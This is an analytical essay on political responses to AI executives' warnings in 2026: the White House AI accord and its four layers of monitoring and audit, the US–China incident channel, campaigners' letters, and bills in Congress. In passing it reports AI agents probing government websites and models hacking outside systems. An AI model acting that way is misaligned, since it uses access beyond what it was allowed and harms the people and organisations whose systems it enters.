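The companies wanted Washington to take the lead. Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that, on the day of the petition, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea.

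By 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump had rejected guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios. He dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", ABC News reported. It also noted that AI had been driving much of America's recent economic growth, which gave any president a reason not to slow it.

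The essay may have made Trump more hostile to regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and a politician's followers can turn against a proposal if they dislike the person making it. But Trump had favoured light regulation since returning to office, so the essay can't have caused that position.

### The United Nations and China

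Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. This was remarkable access for two company heads, but the briefing did not oblige governments to act. It is evidence that diplomats were paying attention to AI, though the breach would have given them a reason to do so anyway.

Two days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement resembles the last step in Amodei's September plan, coordination with authoritarian governments. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for the reporting channel.

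Amodei's essay is unlikely to have persuaded Beijing to talk, although the timing fits. Officials usually prepare summit agreements well in advance, and the essay was only 13 days old. The Chinese government had also publicly rejected Amodei's call to slow down. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air, a conservative American website. An incident channel is also a more natural response to the breach than to a warning about the speed of research, because it lets countries tell each other what has gone wrong but does not slow research.

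Amodei wanted cooperation with China on safety, but also tight export controls that would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment. He argued that a larger American lead would give companies time to be careful. From Beijing's point of view, China would be helping to manage a race while accepting a disadvantage in it. That makes the essay harder to use as a basis for negotiation, whatever its effect on American opinion.

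The British prime minister proposed a pact on AI, and Hassabis endorsed it. Like his signature on the extinction statement, the endorsement required nothing of Google. His support for particular terms that constrained Google's own research would be more informative.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 15 days after dismissing guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The one-page text sets out four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

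1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
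4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it directly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single method of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and outsiders would struggle to compare companies' results.

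The accord might still acquire some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It could try the same argument against a developer that advertised an independent audit and never arranged one. But a breach of a vague promise is hard to prove, and a company could meet much of the accord with procedures it already had.

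The range of signatories is another reason to doubt that the accord required them to give up much. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg had mocked such talk in July, but both signed. Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step". The fact that both men signed is therefore not evidence of which of them is more worried about AI.

The reference to hacking looks like a response to the summer's break-ins. The outside evaluators are a weaker version of Amodei's embedded evaluators, with no promise of employee-like access. Outside audits had already appeared in the 2023 pause letter. None of the four layers limits the pace of development or the use of AI in AI research, which were the main subjects of the essay and the petition.

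Trump also had new reasons to act that were unrelated to the essay. Later in September, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, though this came too late to influence the text, which was already prepared. By the standards used for the 2023 measures, the evidence that the essay led to the accord is weak. As with the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the terms more likely came from the companies' direct dealings with the White House than from anything they published.

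The White House and Amodei drew different conclusions from the signing. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. In November Amodei argued that one company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

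Trump also signed an executive order that day directing the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. A federal definition can determine which companies a later law covers. If "Super Intelligence" means all AI, a bill to ban superintelligence would need a different term for what it prohibits.

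### What campaigners asked the Senate to do

Two weeks before the accord, on 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the statements of 2023, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores and Daniel Kokotajlo signed as individuals.

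They said AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" and wanted the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" instead. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for a federal law that would let states pass stricter rules.

The letter justifies these demands by citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts". It doesn't mention the executives' warnings, although Amodei's essay had come out four days earlier and received enormous attention. Many of these groups had wanted regulation for years, so they probably chose the reasons they expected to persuade senators. They seem to have thought that a break-in and a resignation would do this better than a chief executive's opinion.

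The letter also makes it harder to tell who influenced whom. Amodei's November essay called for compulsory tests and a federal law that set a minimum, both of which the coalition had requested ten weeks earlier. His essay could have helped the campaigners by showing that a company would accept their terms, but he may have adopted some of those terms because campaigners were already pressing for them.

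Writing in a left-leaning magazine, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Congress was overreacting. They said that the government could use existing laws, and that the companies' enormous spending could be the real reason they wanted a slowdown. Concern about spending would explain a request for joint limits, but not one for continued liability or for a government power to block releases. Existing laws may punish some kinds of damage after it happens, but they don't generally require anyone to test a frontier model before using it.

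### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Republicans keep the majority until January 2027. Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Axios counted no new federal law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. This had not changed by 4 December, when an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, described several bills and drafts circulating but no consensus on what a final law should contain.

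The proposals seem to have different origins:

| Proposal in Congress | Closest earlier request or event |
|---|---|
| A "kill switch", so that companies can stop their systems in a breach | The Hugging Face breach |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | The break-ins of 2026, though California's SB 53 already required reports |
| Continuous independent evaluation of frontier models | Amodei's embedded evaluators and the coalition letter |
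| Federal safety standards | The coalition letter and Amodei's November essay |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 |

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, proposed the ban. It goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, the statement it most resembles, because it would be permanent. Sanders told the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say nobody can control the technology, which is some evidence that expert warnings supplied an argument for the bill. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Amodei opposes a halt.

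Members of Congress gave several reasons for wanting to act. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes leading Democrats demanding restrictions in late November in response to Axios reports of safety alarms inside AI companies. In early December, Huang's testimony about a security scandal at Nvidia added to the urgency, because lawmakers feared that powerful chips might have reached China. Failures in email, air travel and banking systems had also made people worry about what an AI system could disrupt, even though officials concluded that a cyberattack had not caused them.

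Some senators wanted to reorganise how Congress deals with AI before agreeing on a law. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, proposed a select committee, and his priorities included strong requirements for outside evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He complained that too little had happened since Democrats formed a working group on AI in 2023 and invited technology leaders to advise it. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but no major safety law followed. This is a good reason not to treat the attention AI received in 2026 as a sign that Congress will legislate.

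Democrats will also need Republican votes, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed Hickenlooper's committee but said he hoped the parties could agree on "addressing catastrophic risk". If he means it, his comment matters more than similar ones from Democrats, because his party has mostly followed Trump in resisting regulation.

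A deal with Trump could leave out the dangers that the executives warned about. In March, before the breach and the petition, the White House had sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. It called for measures to protect children, keep electricity prices down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that produced the report on costly signals, suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the framework. The resulting law could deal with several present harms and do little about loss of control. That outcome would be evidence against the view that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

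### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's draft bill

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's November proposals outside Anthropic. Some critics considered them too weak. Casar wrote that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and AI safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* argued that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

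Others saw an attempt at regulatory capture. The most specific accusation comes from the website Hot Air and concerns a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Hot Air reports that the draft classifies any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, although today's leading models take about 10²⁷. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If the report is accurate, the bill would cover a model about as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and therefore affect companies far behind Anthropic. Amodei, however, wrote in November that the regulation his company supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

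This deserves attention because it compares what a company says in public with what it asks legislators for in private. But a company's burden depends on more than the threshold. The draft might exempt companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does, or impose heavier duties only on more capable models. The EU also uses 10²⁵ operations, so Anthropic could have borrowed the figure rather than chosen it to catch smaller competitors. Publishing the draft would answer most of these questions.

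Hot Air's other arguments are hard to reconcile. It objects that the law would bind only American companies while Chinese developers keep releasing cheap, capable open-weight models, but it also claims that Amodei wants to drive foreign models out of the market. A law that burdened only American companies would help Chinese competitors rather than raise their costs. The two claims are consistent only if export controls and measures against distillation, rather than the law, did the damage to Chinese companies.

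### Requests and results

| Request | Who made it | Response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for tools to slow automated AI research | Signatories of the pacing petition | An AI dialogue with China, but no agreed limit on research |
| Evaluators with access like an employee's, required by law | Amodei | A voluntary promise to use outside auditors or evaluators |
| Limits on the pace of progress, agreed among companies | Amodei | Meetings on safety standards, with no limit on pace |
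| Coordination with authoritarian states | Amodei | A US–China channel for reporting incidents |
| Compulsory tests, with power to block a model | Amodei and, in part, the coalition | Bills and drafts; federal testing remains voluntary |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Amodei | None |
| A federal law that states can exceed | Amodei and the coalition | Congress has not decided |

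Governments did the most to meet the company requests that were easiest to grant. The accord and the incident channel let politicians show that they were responding without stopping anyone from training or releasing a model. Anthropic's proposals for workers, which included wage insurance and an expanded social safety net, would have cost the government a lot of money and were not in the accord.

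Simple regulatory capture doesn't explain these results either. Any company that wanted a licensing law to hold back its rivals failed to get one. Those that wanted to avoid binding rules, which describes Nvidia and Meta better than Anthropic, got most of what they wanted. OpenAI is harder to place, because its representatives told reporters that the industry would need independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate, which is roughly what the accord provides.

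### Little effect, a substitute for law, or too early to tell

The argument that the statements had little effect rests on the content of the measures. The breach explains the accord's reference to hacking, the incident channel, the kill switch and Hawley's inquiry better than the statements do. The petition's signatories and Amodei wanted to slow automated research, and governments had done nothing about that by early December. The warnings may still have helped politicians to see the breach as an early sign of something worse rather than an ordinary security failure. That kind of influence leaves few traces in the text of a measure, so the lack of them doesn't rule it out.

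The best evidence that voluntary measures displaced law comes from the White House. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks treated the accord as an achievement in itself. But the accord could displace a law only if one was otherwise likely, and Trump had already rejected guardrails while Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. After the signing, legislators circulated more proposals, and Amodei asked for a stricter law than before. The accord could do more damage in 2027, when senators who oppose a bill will be able to argue that the companies already employ auditors. Companies that sincerely regard the accord as a start could respond by supporting a bill that makes the four layers compulsory and lets a public agency choose the auditors.

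The lack of a federal law is also weak evidence so far about whether the warnings will influence Congress. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% estimate that they will greatly influence it. The chance of a new law within twelve weeks might be 5% if they do and 1% if they don't. After twelve weeks without a law, the observer's estimate should fall only to 49%. The EU took three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission proposed it. If the new Congress also passes nothing in its two years, that will be much stronger evidence, though a veto by Trump would make the warnings' effect on legislators less clear.

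The evidence up to early December supports a limited effect better than displacement. The statements gave legislators and campaigners arguments and a detailed proposal, but the break-ins account for most of what governments did. A good test for 2027 is whether Congress adopts the waiting period in Amodei's essay, which would make developers wait before they use a new model to build the next. The leading proposals that WPXI lists do not include a waiting period, and the Hugging Face breach gives no particular reason for one, so if Congress adopts it, the essay will be a much more likely source than the breach.
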